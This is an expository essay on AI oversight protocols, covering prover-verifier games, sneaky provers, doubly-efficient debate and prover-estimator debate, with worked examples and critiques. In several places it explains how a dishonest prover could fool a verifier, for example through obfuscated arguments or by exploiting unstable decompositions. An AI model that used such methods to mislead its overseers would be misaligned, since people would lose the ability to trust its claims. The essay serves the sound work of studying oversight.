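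By Theorem 3, if the players choose their strategies simultaneously, before learning the instance, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium. As in the first half of Theorem 2, this is because neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium. In Conitzer's example of a leader that commits to playing down, commitment made possible an outcome that simultaneous play excluded. Here, commitment only ensures that the players reach the useful Nash equilibrium instead of a useless one.

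The two orderings without a failure differ in whether the prover must choose a single policy for all problems or can tailor its message to each one. Anil and colleagues use both as stress tests. They freeze a trained verifier, then either keep training the prover against it or search directly for the most convincing message on each input.

### Proof systems that allow some error

Theorem 2 assumes that the verifier has a rule that no prover can fool. Hammond and Adam-Day object that this assumption gives up most of the power of interactive proofs. Any problem that has a proof system with no soundness error belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. If the verifier may ask random questions over several rounds and occasionally make mistakes, the class grows to PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a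 moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

In a familiar example, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. No single message can prove this. But the verifier can hide the balls, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether they were swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise it has to guess, and its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is about 1 in 1,000. The prover can know the whole procedure as long as it doesn't see the coin, just as the firm could know the inspection rate but not the inspector's schedule.

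Hammond and Adam-Day therefore use a standard that allows errors. The completeness error is the highest probability that the verifier rejects a correct claim from the honest prover. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any prover can get the verifier to accept an incorrect claim. A proof system is valid if these two errors add up to less than 1. The threshold is 1 because a verifier that ignores the prover and accepts with probability *q* has a completeness error of 1 − *q* and a soundness error of *q*, which add up to 1. If the sum is below 1, the verifier accepts correct claims more often than incorrect ones, and repeating the protocol can widen the difference.

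They argue that, by this standard, verifier-led equilibrium in the single-message game is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system. Their counterexample has four inputs, from 0 to 3, and the correct answer is "yes" for the odd ones. The verifier always accepts message 1, accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8, and never accepts message 3.

| Input | Right answer | Honest prover sends | Verifier accepts | Rival prover sends | Verifier accepts |
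|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | always | 1 | always |
| 2 | no | 0 | 3/8 | 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | always | 1 | always |

The honest prover gets every correct claim accepted, so the completeness error is 0. The rival gets an incorrect claim accepted with probability 5/8, and no available prover does better, so the soundness error is 5/8. The errors add up to 5/8, which is low enough for the system to be valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because the honest prover would gain by switching to the rival's policy. A valid system can easily fail to be an equilibrium, because validity only requires the errors to stay below a threshold, even if a player could gain by switching.

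An equilibrium can also be invalid, because the players' losses are averages while validity depends on the worst input. Suppose that 98% of submissions are ordinary code and 2% are unusual, and that the verifier cannot tell which is which. One checking method is always right about ordinary code and always wrong about unusual code, and a second is right 60% of the time about both. Using only the second method would give a valid system, with two errors of 0.4 each. But a verifier that minimises its average log loss uses the first method 95% of the time. It is then right about 98% of ordinary submissions but only 3% of unusual ones, so its two errors are 0.97 each.

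### A game with several rounds and worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day propose a different game, which they call nip, for "neural interactive proof". The players take turns sending messages, so the verifier can ask questions, which it can't do in the single-message game. One of their test problems is to decide whether two networks of nodes have the same structure. The verifier can pick a random node in one network and ask the prover for the matching node in the other.

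The losses also change. Let *C* be the verifier's highest probability of error on any input where "yes" is right, and *S* its highest probability of error where "no" is right. The verifier minimises *C* + *S*, while the prover minimises *C* − *S* and so does best when the verifier answers "yes" whether or not that is right. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies in this game is a valid proof system if and only if it is an approximate verifier-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

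An "approximate" equilibrium here allows much larger errors than the small α of the previous section. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the smallest total error of any valid system, so if the best system has two errors of 0.1 each, the tolerance is 0.8. The verifier's tolerance also admits strategies whose total error is below 1. The match between equilibrium and validity therefore depends largely on the choice of tolerances, and it doesn't ensure that the verifier is usually right. For example, a system with *C* = 0 and *S* = 0.9 qualifies, but its developers would have to run it 44 times, and reject after any failure, to bring the soundness error below 1%.

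Their leader plans for the follower's worst equilibrium response, which makes their definition of equilibrium more cautious than the one Anil and colleagues use. This suits oversight, because a verifier has no reason to expect a prover it doesn't trust to choose the response that helps it. In the erasure game, for example, such a verifier wouldn't count on an indifferent prover to certify anything, and would report 0.01 after a blank instead of 0. The verifier's own tolerance lets it settle on such a rule, as the inspector's did under adverse ties.

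Worst-case losses are hard to use in training because a limited set of examples may not include the worst input. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore consider a third player, an adversary that looks for the correct claim and the incorrect claim on which the verifier errs most. They prove that adding the adversary leaves the verifier's and prover's equilibrium strategies unchanged if the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The adversary must be able to produce any input and know its right answer, which may be unrealistic where people need oversight most.

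The game also extends to two provers that may agree on a joint plan beforehand but cannot communicate during play. The verifier can then cross-examine them, which in theory lets it check a larger class of problems. Valid proof systems correspond to approximate equilibria in this game too, as long as the definition allows the provers to coordinate through shared randomness.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

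In the games above, the prover defends a claim it is given, but a language model usually has to find an answer as well as defend it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) adapts the game to this case. The prover receives a problem with a single correct answer and writes a solution, and the verifier gives the solution a score between 0 and 1. The verifier's loss is zero only if correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones score 0.

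The prover plays one of two roles, with equal probability. A helpful prover should write a correct solution that scores well, and a sneaky prover should write an incorrect solution that scores well. The reward must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score. For example, the reward could be the verifier's score, plus 2 if the solution fits the role. A helpful prover would then earn 2 for a correct solution that scores 0, and only 1 for an incorrect solution that scores 1.

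Kirchner and colleagues prove that if the prover can use any deterministic rule for turning problems into solutions, verifier-led Stackelberg equilibria correspond exactly to complete and sound protocols. A protocol is complete here if the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and always gets a score of 1, and sound if every incorrect solution gets a score of 0.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, set out a similar proof for their own version of the game. Applied to helpful and sneaky provers, the argument from equilibrium to a good protocol has three steps:

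- A verifier that graded every solution correctly would have zero loss, so a verifier that leads must also have zero loss in equilibrium.
- The helpful prover writes correct solutions, since any of them earns more than any incorrect one. The verifier can have zero loss only if it scores these solutions at 1, which gives completeness.
- The sneaky prover writes incorrect solutions, and chooses the one with the highest score. The verifier can have zero loss only if that score is 0, so all other incorrect solutions must also score 0, which gives soundness.

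Conversely, a complete and sound verifier has zero loss. The helpful prover gets the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover scores 0 on every incorrect solution, so neither can improve.

The rewards are finite, which avoids the case of the prover that has nothing to lose. The sneaky role also makes the prover look for the verifier's worst mistake on every problem, including those an honest prover would have answered correctly.

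The first step of the argument relies on a demanding assumption. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would not need a prover. A weaker verifier can have zero loss only if each problem has a correct solution in some form that the verifier can distinguish from all incorrect solutions, so that it can accept that form and reject everything else. Otherwise, the equilibrium is only the verifier's best compromise and may be neither complete nor sound.

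Kirchner and colleagues also point out that real language models don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because their outputs are probabilistic and they can implement only some of the possible rules for solving problems. Training isn't guaranteed to find a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. Outside the theorem, Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness covers only provers with the same size, architecture and training method as the helpful one, so a verifier that meets it may still accept bad solutions from a larger model.

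### Separating the solver from the translator

Completeness in this sense requires the prover to solve every problem and to produce solutions that the verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues found in their experiments that provers trained to do both solved fewer problems than provers trained only to be correct, and they called this loss a legibility tax. They suggested training a separate model to turn solutions into a form that people can check, and Kim and Lee build a game around this division of labour.

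A solver, trained only to be correct and then frozen, writes a solution, which a translator rewrites for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator earns more for keeping the solver's final answer, and more still for a higher score. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one. Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-led equilibria are exactly the arrangements with three properties: the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier gives the translation a score of 1 whenever that answer is correct, and no incorrect solution scores above 0.

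If the solver answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, then in equilibrium the verifier accepts the translations of those 80 answers and rejects the other 20. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness, this system would fail because of the 20 wrong answers, even though nobody would have been misled. On those 20 problems, the translator is trying to fool the verifier in both of its roles, because even the faithful role requires it to defend a wrong answer.

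"Faithful" refers only to the final answer. The translator may justify that answer with reasoning the solver never used, so the game can make an answer checkable without revealing how the solver reached it. This may not matter for a mathematics problem, but it matters more if the overseer wants to know why a system recommends something as well as whether the recommendation is correct.

### Fixed public verifiers

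The verifier in a classical interactive proof is a fixed, public algorithm rather than a trained model, and its designers prove that it is sound. It acts as the Stackelberg leader, since every prover can study its strategy in advance, though not the random choices it will make. Soundness is a stronger guarantee than a Stackelberg equilibrium provides because it holds whatever the prover's objective, even if its response isn't optimal. To rely on soundness, designers therefore don't have to know which objective a trained system pursues, though completeness still requires a prover that cooperates.

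In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) try to apply such proofs to AI oversight with a single prover. They want to avoid relying on debate because, in their view, it requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their protocols are doubly efficient, meaning that an honest prover needs only a feasible amount of computation and the verifier needs far less. The verifier must also consult the oracle much less often than the computation it is checking does.

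The main obstacle is the oracle, because classical protocols use the mathematical structure of a computation and an oracle that represents human judgement is a black box. A result relativises if it still holds when the computation can consult any oracle. The classical theorem that a single prover can prove every problem in PSPACE does not relativise. The corresponding theorem for debate does, which is one reason safety researchers turned to debate. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover protocol can work for every computation with an oracle. If one wrong answer from the oracle could change the result, the verifier would have to check every answer.

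Their first way around this is to require robustness, which means that the result must stay the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols then works as follows:

- The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
- The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the computation gives the claimed result when it uses the answers on the list.
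- The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle.

If the result can survive errors in 5% of the answers, checking about 60 random entries is enough, as in the earlier code review. If more than 5% of the list is wrong, the verifier will probably notice, and otherwise the result is still right. The fingerprint prevents the prover from changing the list after seeing which entries the verifier requests. It commits the prover to a message during play, but the verifier is still the leader because it fixed its whole strategy before play began.

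The fingerprint is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against any prover, but it needs many more rounds, and its number of oracle queries grows with the number of layers in the computation. The questions in each layer depend on answers from earlier ones.

Their second approach requires no robustness but assumes that the oracle's answers are the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if there are a million possible points, a single random check will expose a false polynomial at least 99.99% of the time. The verifier needs only one oracle query. Chen and colleagues point out that any fixed database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But the answer to a query on the extended version is generally a weighted sum of all the entries,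 so someone trustworthy has to compute it. Nobody has shown that human judgement has such a structure.

Robustness is the more plausible condition for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that changes with a few of their answers would not mean much. Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural and add that designers can often create robustness through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

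Redundancy helps less when the result depends on every one of those majorities. Suppose a claim is true only if the right answer to each of 1,000 questions is "yes", and five people answer each question. Three wrong answers to the same question, out of 5,000 answers, can change the result. The verifier would have to check more than 3,000 answers at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three. The claim that a program has no bugs is like this, which is why the earlier code review needed a critic.

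## Prover-estimator debate, in which the prover commits first

A critic can direct a verifier to a bug only if the critic can find it. The first debate protocol, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, avoided this difficulty by assuming that both debaters had unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing a fatal error that nobody could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

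### Flaws that neither side can locate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with prime numbers. Suppose a prover claims that a number *N* is prime, although *N* is the product of two primes with about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to find out quickly that *N* is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this.

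The prover divides the whole numbers from 2 to √*N* into ten intervals and makes a subclaim about each one, that it contains no factor of *N*. Nine of these subclaims are true and one is false. The critic knows this but can't identify the false subclaim without learning roughly where the factor is. If it guesses correctly, the prover divides that interval into ten smaller ones and the critic has to guess again. It takes about 300 rounds to reach a single number, so the chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

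A judge can't solve this by siding with the critic whenever the critic says that an argument must be wrong somewhere. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct proof, such as the proof that the Miller–Rabin test works. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who defends it and another who claims it contains an error but can't find it. Almost any step the judge checks will be correct, even in the dishonest argument.

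Barnes and Christiano doubt that the primality example would fool a judge, who might realise that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They were more concerned about the physics questions in their experiments, for which they found a general recipe for arguing dishonestly. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and implies its answer, then repeats the process. Eventually it will probably have assumed several false claims without knowing which ones are false.

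The honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. In two partial examples, the debaters had reached about 30 steps after expanding less than half of the argument. Where a judge would have to decide, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of 96% and about 100%.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes the problem by dropping recursion. The debater with the correct answer should need little more computation than it takes to solve the task, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the solution is. For a legal contract, a human rater would see the same small number of sentences regardless of the contract's length.

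The prover writes out every step in a form a person could judge. The opponent may stop the debate at one step, and the verifier then checks only that step. The opponent can go through the steps as the prover produces them, so it doesn't have to guess where an error is. A prover defending the false claim about *N* in this way would have to write out about 10³⁰⁰ trial divisions and could never finish, while an honest prover can write out the Miller–Rabin test.

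*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reprints the version for human judgements that vary. At each step, the prover states the probability that the answer is "yes". The two debaters then determine the answer for that step with a random number, which they generate jointly so that neither controls it. If the opponent stops the debate, the verifier samples human judgements on the disputed step and compares their average with the prover's probability.

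The number of samples depends on *K*, not on the length of the argument. *K* measures how strongly errors in the judgements can change the result. Even with *K* = 1, the formula gives about 20 million judgements if its logarithm is natural. Such formulas usually overestimate the number needed, so a practical system might need far fewer.

The main drawback is that the prover must write out the full argument. For a code change, it would have to document how and why every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Many true claims may have no argument that is both short enough for an AI system to write and simple enough for a person to judge. Recursive debate was attractive because the debaters would only have to expand the parts they disagreed about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore try to keep recursion without requiring anyone to find the flaw.

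### How prover-estimator debate works

In prover-estimator debate, the prover's opponent is an estimator, which only assigns probabilities to subclaims and never has to identify a false one. If the prover disputes a probability, it must specify which one and whether it is too high or too low.

The protocol has *d* rounds of decomposition and a parameter ρ, the stability bound, which the next part explains. In the July 2026 version, it works as follows:

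1. The prover states whether the main claim is true or false.
2. The estimator gives a probability that the claim is true. The verifier draws a random verdict with that probability and pays the prover 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the verdict matches the prover's answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right. It then breaks the claim into subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim holds, given the answers to the subclaims.
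4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims, so it can express beliefs such as "exactly one of these is false".
5. The verifier draws one combination from these probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't. It compares this result with the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. The prover gains the difference, multiplied by the weight for that round, if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses it if it predicted the wrong direction.
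6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round, together with the estimator's probability for it.
7. After *d* rounds, the oracle judges the last chosen subclaim. The prover gains or loses the difference between the oracle's answer and the estimator's probability, again depending on whether it predicted the direction.

The estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's. The weight is 1/ρᵈ in the first round, grows by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 at the oracle's check. The protocol's printed payoff formula leaves out the initial payment in step 2, but the proofs include it.

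As another safeguard, the oracle examines evidence from a fresh copy of the prover that isn't shown how the debate reached this point. The prover therefore can't give conflicting accounts of the evidence in different branches of the argument.

Suppose ρ = 2 and there is one round of decomposition. The prover truthfully claims that a code change is correct and offers two subclaims, one that the code handles valid inputs properly and one that it rejects invalid inputs. The main claim holds only if both subclaims do. The initial payment is worth up to 1/4, the consistency check has weight 1/2, and the oracle's check has weight 1. The table shows the honest prover's average payoff.

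| Estimator's probabilities | Initial payment | Consistency check | Oracle's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim 1, each subclaim 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Main claim 0.6, each subclaim 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Main claim 0.6, each subclaim 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Main claim 0.6, each subclaim 0.8 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

An estimator that first gives the true claim a probability of 0.6 reduces its initial payment by 0.1. If it then gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the main claim is certain, and the prover collects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the inconsistency. The estimator can avoid the inconsistency by spreading its error over the subclaims. It gives a probability of 0.2 to only the first being false, 0.2 to only the second being false, and 0.6 to both being true. These numbers are consistent with 0.6 for the main claim, but each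 subclaim now has a probability of 0.8, and the prover collects 0.2 when the oracle finds that the one it picked is true. In either case, the lie leaves the estimator 0.1 worse off overall.

### Stability

In the example, an error of 0.2 in each subclaim allowed an error of 0.4 in the main claim. The stability bound ρ limits the ratio between these errors. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims are each off by at most *e*, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most ρ*e*. This must hold however the estimator correlates its errors.

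Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability with a common check in reviews of scientific evidence, in which researchers leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose researchers use nine studies, all of them sound, to argue that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the rule is to accept the claim if at least five of the studies are sound. If the estimator gives each study a probability of 1 − *e* of being sound, the expected number of unsound studies is 9*e*. The claim fails only if at least five are unsound, so its probability of failing is at most 9*e*/5, and ρ = 1.8.

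If the claim requires all nine studies to be sound, the estimator can make it fail with only one study unsound at a time. The claim's probability of failing can then reach 9*e*, so ρ = 9. The difference grows with every round, because an honest prover facing an honest estimator earns only the initial payment of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. The next table assumes six rounds with nine subclaims each, which gives an argument with 531,441 pieces of evidence at the bottom.

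| Rule at every level | ρ | Honest prover's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claim holds if at least 5 of 9 subclaims hold | 1.8 | about 1/61 |
| Claim holds if at least 8 of 9 hold | 4.5 | about 1/37,000 |
| Claim holds only if all 9 hold | 9 | about 1/4,800,000 |
| Claim depends on one subclaim only | 1 | 1 |

The argument in the last row is easy to defend in this protocol, although a scientist would call a conclusion fragile if it depended on one study. The estimator can't lower the main probability without lowering that study's probability equally, and the prover can tell which study to pick. An argument is unstable here when the estimator can lower the probabilities of many subclaims by a small amount each.

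The smallest possible ρ is equal to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in computer science. It measures how many separate groups of inputs can each be changed to reverse the result of a yes-or-no rule, counting overlapping groups fractionally. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from this equivalence and looks for a protocol that is optimal for each individual problem.

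### One honest prover against every estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in the completeness half of their main theorem that a single honest prover earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average against every estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. The result requires a ρ-stable decomposition and a prover that can answer every subclaim that comes up. If each condition fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee covers at least 98% of them.

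The honest prover says that the estimator's probability is too low if the current claim is true and too high if it is false. The prover loses nothing by this when the estimator is exactly right, because the difference is then zero. It then picks the subclaim with the largest error.

With two rounds of decomposition, call the estimator's error on the main claim *e*₀, its largest error on the first set of subclaims *e*₁ and its largest error on the second set *e*₂. The prover's average payoff, compared with what it gets from an honest estimator, changes as follows:

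- The initial payment falls by *e*₀/ρ³.
- In the first round, the subclaims can account for an error of at most ρ*e*₁ in the main claim. The prover gains at least (*e*₀ − ρ*e*₁)/ρ², which equals *e*₀/ρ² − *e*₁/ρ.
- In the second round, it gains at least (*e*₁ − ρ*e*₂)/ρ, which equals *e*₁/ρ − *e*₂.
- At the oracle's check, it gains *e*₂.

The terms with *e*₁ and *e*₂ cancel, and the prover gains at least *e*₀/ρ² − *e*₀/ρ³. With *d* rounds, this lower bound is *e*₀(1/ρᵈ − 1/ρᵈ⁺¹), which is never negative because ρ is at least 1. In the earlier example it is 0.4 × (1/2 − 1/4) = 0.1. The sum printed in the July 2026 version appears to add an error term that it should subtract at the bottom level, but the total is right.

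The weights have to grow by a factor of ρ because an estimator can shrink its error by that factor each time it passes the error down to the next set of subclaims. The larger weight exactly cancels this reduction, so the estimator gains nothing by delaying discovery.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require the question to have a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no. The proof need not be short, because the debate covers only one path through the argument, but some questions still don't meet this requirement. For example, a single failing input proves that a program has a bug, but if the program has no bugs, there may be no proof of this that a person could check, even in pieces.

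### An estimator for every prover

Soundness is harder to achieve than completeness because the estimator must deny a dishonest prover a reward even if the prover chooses an unstable decomposition, with subclaims that neither side can answer. In the primality example, the estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and assigns a probability of 0 to the claim that *N* is prime. It then says that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each subclaim therefore has a probability of 0.9, but the probability that all ten hold is 0, so the estimates are consistent.

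The prover picks an interval and divides it into ten parts. The estimator then gives a probability of 0.9 to all ten parts being free of factors, and 0.01 to each part being the one that contains a factor. Each new subclaim, that a particular part contains no factor, therefore has a probability of 0.99, which rises to 0.999 after a third round. The oracle will almost certainly find the last subclaim true. A prover that has said "too low" then gains 0.001, but it loses 0.999 in one debate out of a thousand, so it gains nothing on average. Saying "too high" would not improve that average.

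Although the estimator has not found the flaw, the prover can't gain anything by disputing its probabilities because it can't improve on them. The prover also gets no initial reward, because the estimator gave the prover's false answer a probability of 0. If the prover had answered that *N* is composite, it would have received the full reward.

To extend this beyond examples where the right probabilities are obvious, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use indistinguishability. They consider a set of tests, each a small computation that may run the prover's policy. A test takes a question, the estimator's probabilities and a set of answers, and returns a number. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every test's average output differs by at most δ between the true answers and answers the verifier draws from those probabilities.

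The proof constructs such an estimator for a given prover:

1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability.
2. Look for a test whose average result differs by at least δ between true answers and drawn answers.
3. If there is one, change the probabilities slightly in the direction that reduces the difference, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop.

The number of corrections is limited. Each correction is a step of online gradient descent, a method for making a series of choices when the penalty for each becomes known only afterwards. By a standard theorem, after *T* steps the method's average penalty exceeds that of the best fixed choice by at most *C*/√*T*, where *C* depends on the size of the problem. Reporting the truth is one fixed choice, and its penalty is lower than that of the current probabilities by at least δ at every step where a test succeeds. So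 δ is at most *C*/√*T*, and *T* is at most *C*²/δ². Halving the tolerance δ quadruples this limit.

The finished estimator only needs to repeat these corrections, and each one requires running the prover's policy a few times, which limits the estimator's size relative to the prover's. For *q* subclaims per round and questions of length *n*, the estimator's size is at most proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*²/η², where η is the total amount by which the prover may exceed its limit.

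The tests include the calculation of the prover's own reward, so in any round, replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes the average reward by less than δ. With true answers, the rule gives the correct verdict on the current claim, so the prover is rewarded only for errors in the previous round's probability. That probability was also indistinguishable from the truth, so these errors add less than another δ. The prover's average reward is therefore less than 2δ per round.

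That leaves the initial payment. The prover can't tell a verdict drawn from the estimator's probability from the true answer, so the two match its own answer about equally often. Soundness follows: for every prover, there is an estimator of the stated size that holds the prover's average payoff below

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

With ρ = 2 and one round, an honest prover gets at least 0.25, while a prover that is right on 60% of questions can be limited to about 0.15. The equilibrium theorem in the next section depends on this gap. The guarantee is about averages over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still do well on a particular question.

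Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run the construction, because steps 2 and 3 use the true answers. They prove that an estimator of limited size exists, but training has to find it by other means.

The limit on its size can also be high. With nine subclaims per round, 2^(3*q*) is 2²⁷, or about 134 million. With three, it is 512, but the debate needs twelve rounds instead of six to cover the same 531,441 pieces of evidence. If two out of three subclaims are enough at each level, ρ is 1.5 and the honest prover's payoff is about 1/195 instead of 1/61. Detecting a smaller payoff requires a smaller η, and the size grows with 1/η². A designer therefore has to balance the number of subclaims per round against the number of rounds.

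### Why the prover has to lead

Only the soundness half of the theorem requires the prover to commit first. The honest prover can also do so without risk, because it does well against every estimator. The soundness proof constructs an estimator for a given prover by repeatedly running that prover's policy, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as playing the prover against itself. This requires the prover's strategy to be fixed, so the estimator must be the follower. Soundness is therefore only the weaker ∀∃ guarantee from the earlier comparison.

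The dependence on the prover comes mainly from the later rounds. The estimator's probabilities are accurate on average over the subclaims it receives, and the prover chooses those subclaims. Suppose the estimator gives 0.9 to a certain kind of subclaim because 90% of those the prover sends are true. If a different prover sends subclaims of that kind and only half are true, that prover can say "too high" every time and gain 0.4 on average at the oracle's check. A new estimator built for this prover would give 0.5, and the prover would gain nothing on average.

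In the erasure game that Anil and colleagues studied, letting the prover lead failed because the prover did best by sending the verifier useless messages. The rewards in prover-estimator debate prevent this. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the prover always answers "true" and makes only uninformative subclaims. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 1/2, so with ρ = 2 and one round, the prover gets 0.125. It would get 0.25 by answering correctly. Unlike the prover in the erasure game, this prover can answer "false" and still get the full reward, so it has no reason to hide that a claim is false.

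### The error in the 2025 preprint

The July 2026 version corrects an error in the 2025 preprint. The two versions differ in the probability that goes forward to the next round. To see why this matters, suppose a false claim has two subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which.

In the 2025 protocol, the estimator gave its probabilities one at a time, each conditional on the answers the verifier had already drawn. A sensible estimator would give the first subclaim 1/2. If the verifier then drew "true", the estimator would give the second subclaim 0, since one of them must be false. But the draw was random and revealed nothing about the facts, so the second subclaim was still true half the time. The prover could pick it, say "too low" and gain 0.5 on average at the oracle's check.

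The estimator could protect itself by giving both subclaims a probability of 1/2 regardless of the draw. This implies a probability of 1/4 that both are true, so to stay consistent it would also have to give 1/4 to a main claim that it knew was false. A lying prover would then get a quarter of the honest prover's reward. With ten subclaims, one of them false, the estimator would give each a probability of 0.9, and the lying prover would get about 35% of the honest reward, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. A sound protocol is supposed to reduce the reward for lying to nearly nothing.

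The 2026 version instead carries forward the chosen subclaim's overall probability, regardless of what the verifier drew. In the small case, this probability is 1/2 for either subclaim. The estimator can state that exactly one subclaim is false, give the main claim a probability of 0, and lose nothing.

This correction required a new definition of stability. The 2025 theorem assumed that if no conditional probability was off by more than a small amount, the main claim would be off by less than half that amount. A majority vote over many pieces of evidence could achieve this. But under the 2026 rules, the estimator may state that all nine drug studies are unsound together with probability 0.1. Each study's probability is then off by 0.1, and so is the main claim's, so voting doesn't reduce the error. No decomposition that matters can have ρ below 1, so the new definition allows errors to grow,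 and the new rewards compensate for that growth.

The correction also weakened the theorem's guarantee. In the 2025 preprint, an honest prover's payoff was about 1/*n* on a question of length *n*, even if the full argument had length *n*² or *n*³. In the 2026 version, the payoff is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which may be higher or much lower, depending on the argument.

### Barnes's objection and the authors' replies

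When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the first version of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to other researchers, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen them as a problem of completeness, because a protocol can easily be sound if it refuses to trust any argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to tell a dishonest obfuscated argument from an honest one that is equally long and fragile, and she didn't think the protocol could do this for the examples in her original post.

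Barnes suggested two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments could be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things that AI systems know have a compact and stable argument. She doubted that such an argument always exists, since a system trained on text in an unfamiliar language might know how to translate it without having one for its translations. Second, a protocol might be able to recognise when the debaters could have found a flaw if there were one. Their failure to find a flaw would then be evidence that the argument is sound.

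Irving agreed with her assessment. He added that research since 2020 had mostly used experiments too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hoped to see more studies with human participants and datasets designed for the purpose. Jacob Pfau asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the estimators in the soundness proof might need too much compute to matter. She replied that her concern had always been completeness.

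Barnes's most specific complaint was about stability. The 2025 definition required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error in its subclaims, which ruled out any argument where errors can accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The 2026 definition allows these arguments but makes them computationally demanding. If all nine subclaims must hold at each of six levels, the honest prover's reward is about 1/4,800,000. η must be even smaller to detect that reward, and the bound on the estimator's size then includes a factor of more than 20 trillion. Checking all 531,441 pieces of evidence directly would take far less computation. Barnes had also said that the important quantity was how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest, and debates over long chains of necessary steps still produce it very slowly.

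In his replies, Irving said that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that the prover must know the answers to its subclaims. Without the last requirement, stability would be easy to achieve but useless. One could use algebra to restate almost any problem so that many independent facts bear on the answer, but nobody could work out whether those facts were true.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two systems are similar and the estimator can use whatever the prover knows. In the proof, the estimator does this by running the prover's policy. If a prover could locate the factor of *N*, for example, the estimator could see which interval the prover would choose and lower the probability of that subclaim. Irving agreed that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger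 or very different model. A developer would therefore train the estimator from the same model as the prover, or give it access to the prover's reasoning.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 preprint also describes how to make an unstable argument stable. For each judgement the argument needs, the prover supplies several independent pieces of evidence and the protocol takes a majority vote. An August 2026 post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines what happens if the evidence only appears independent.

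Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If nine pieces are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong about once in 80 million cases. But if all nine rely on the same assumption, which fails 1% of the time, the vote is also wrong 1% of the time, and adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. A judge who checks individual pieces will find each of them 99% reliable in both cases.

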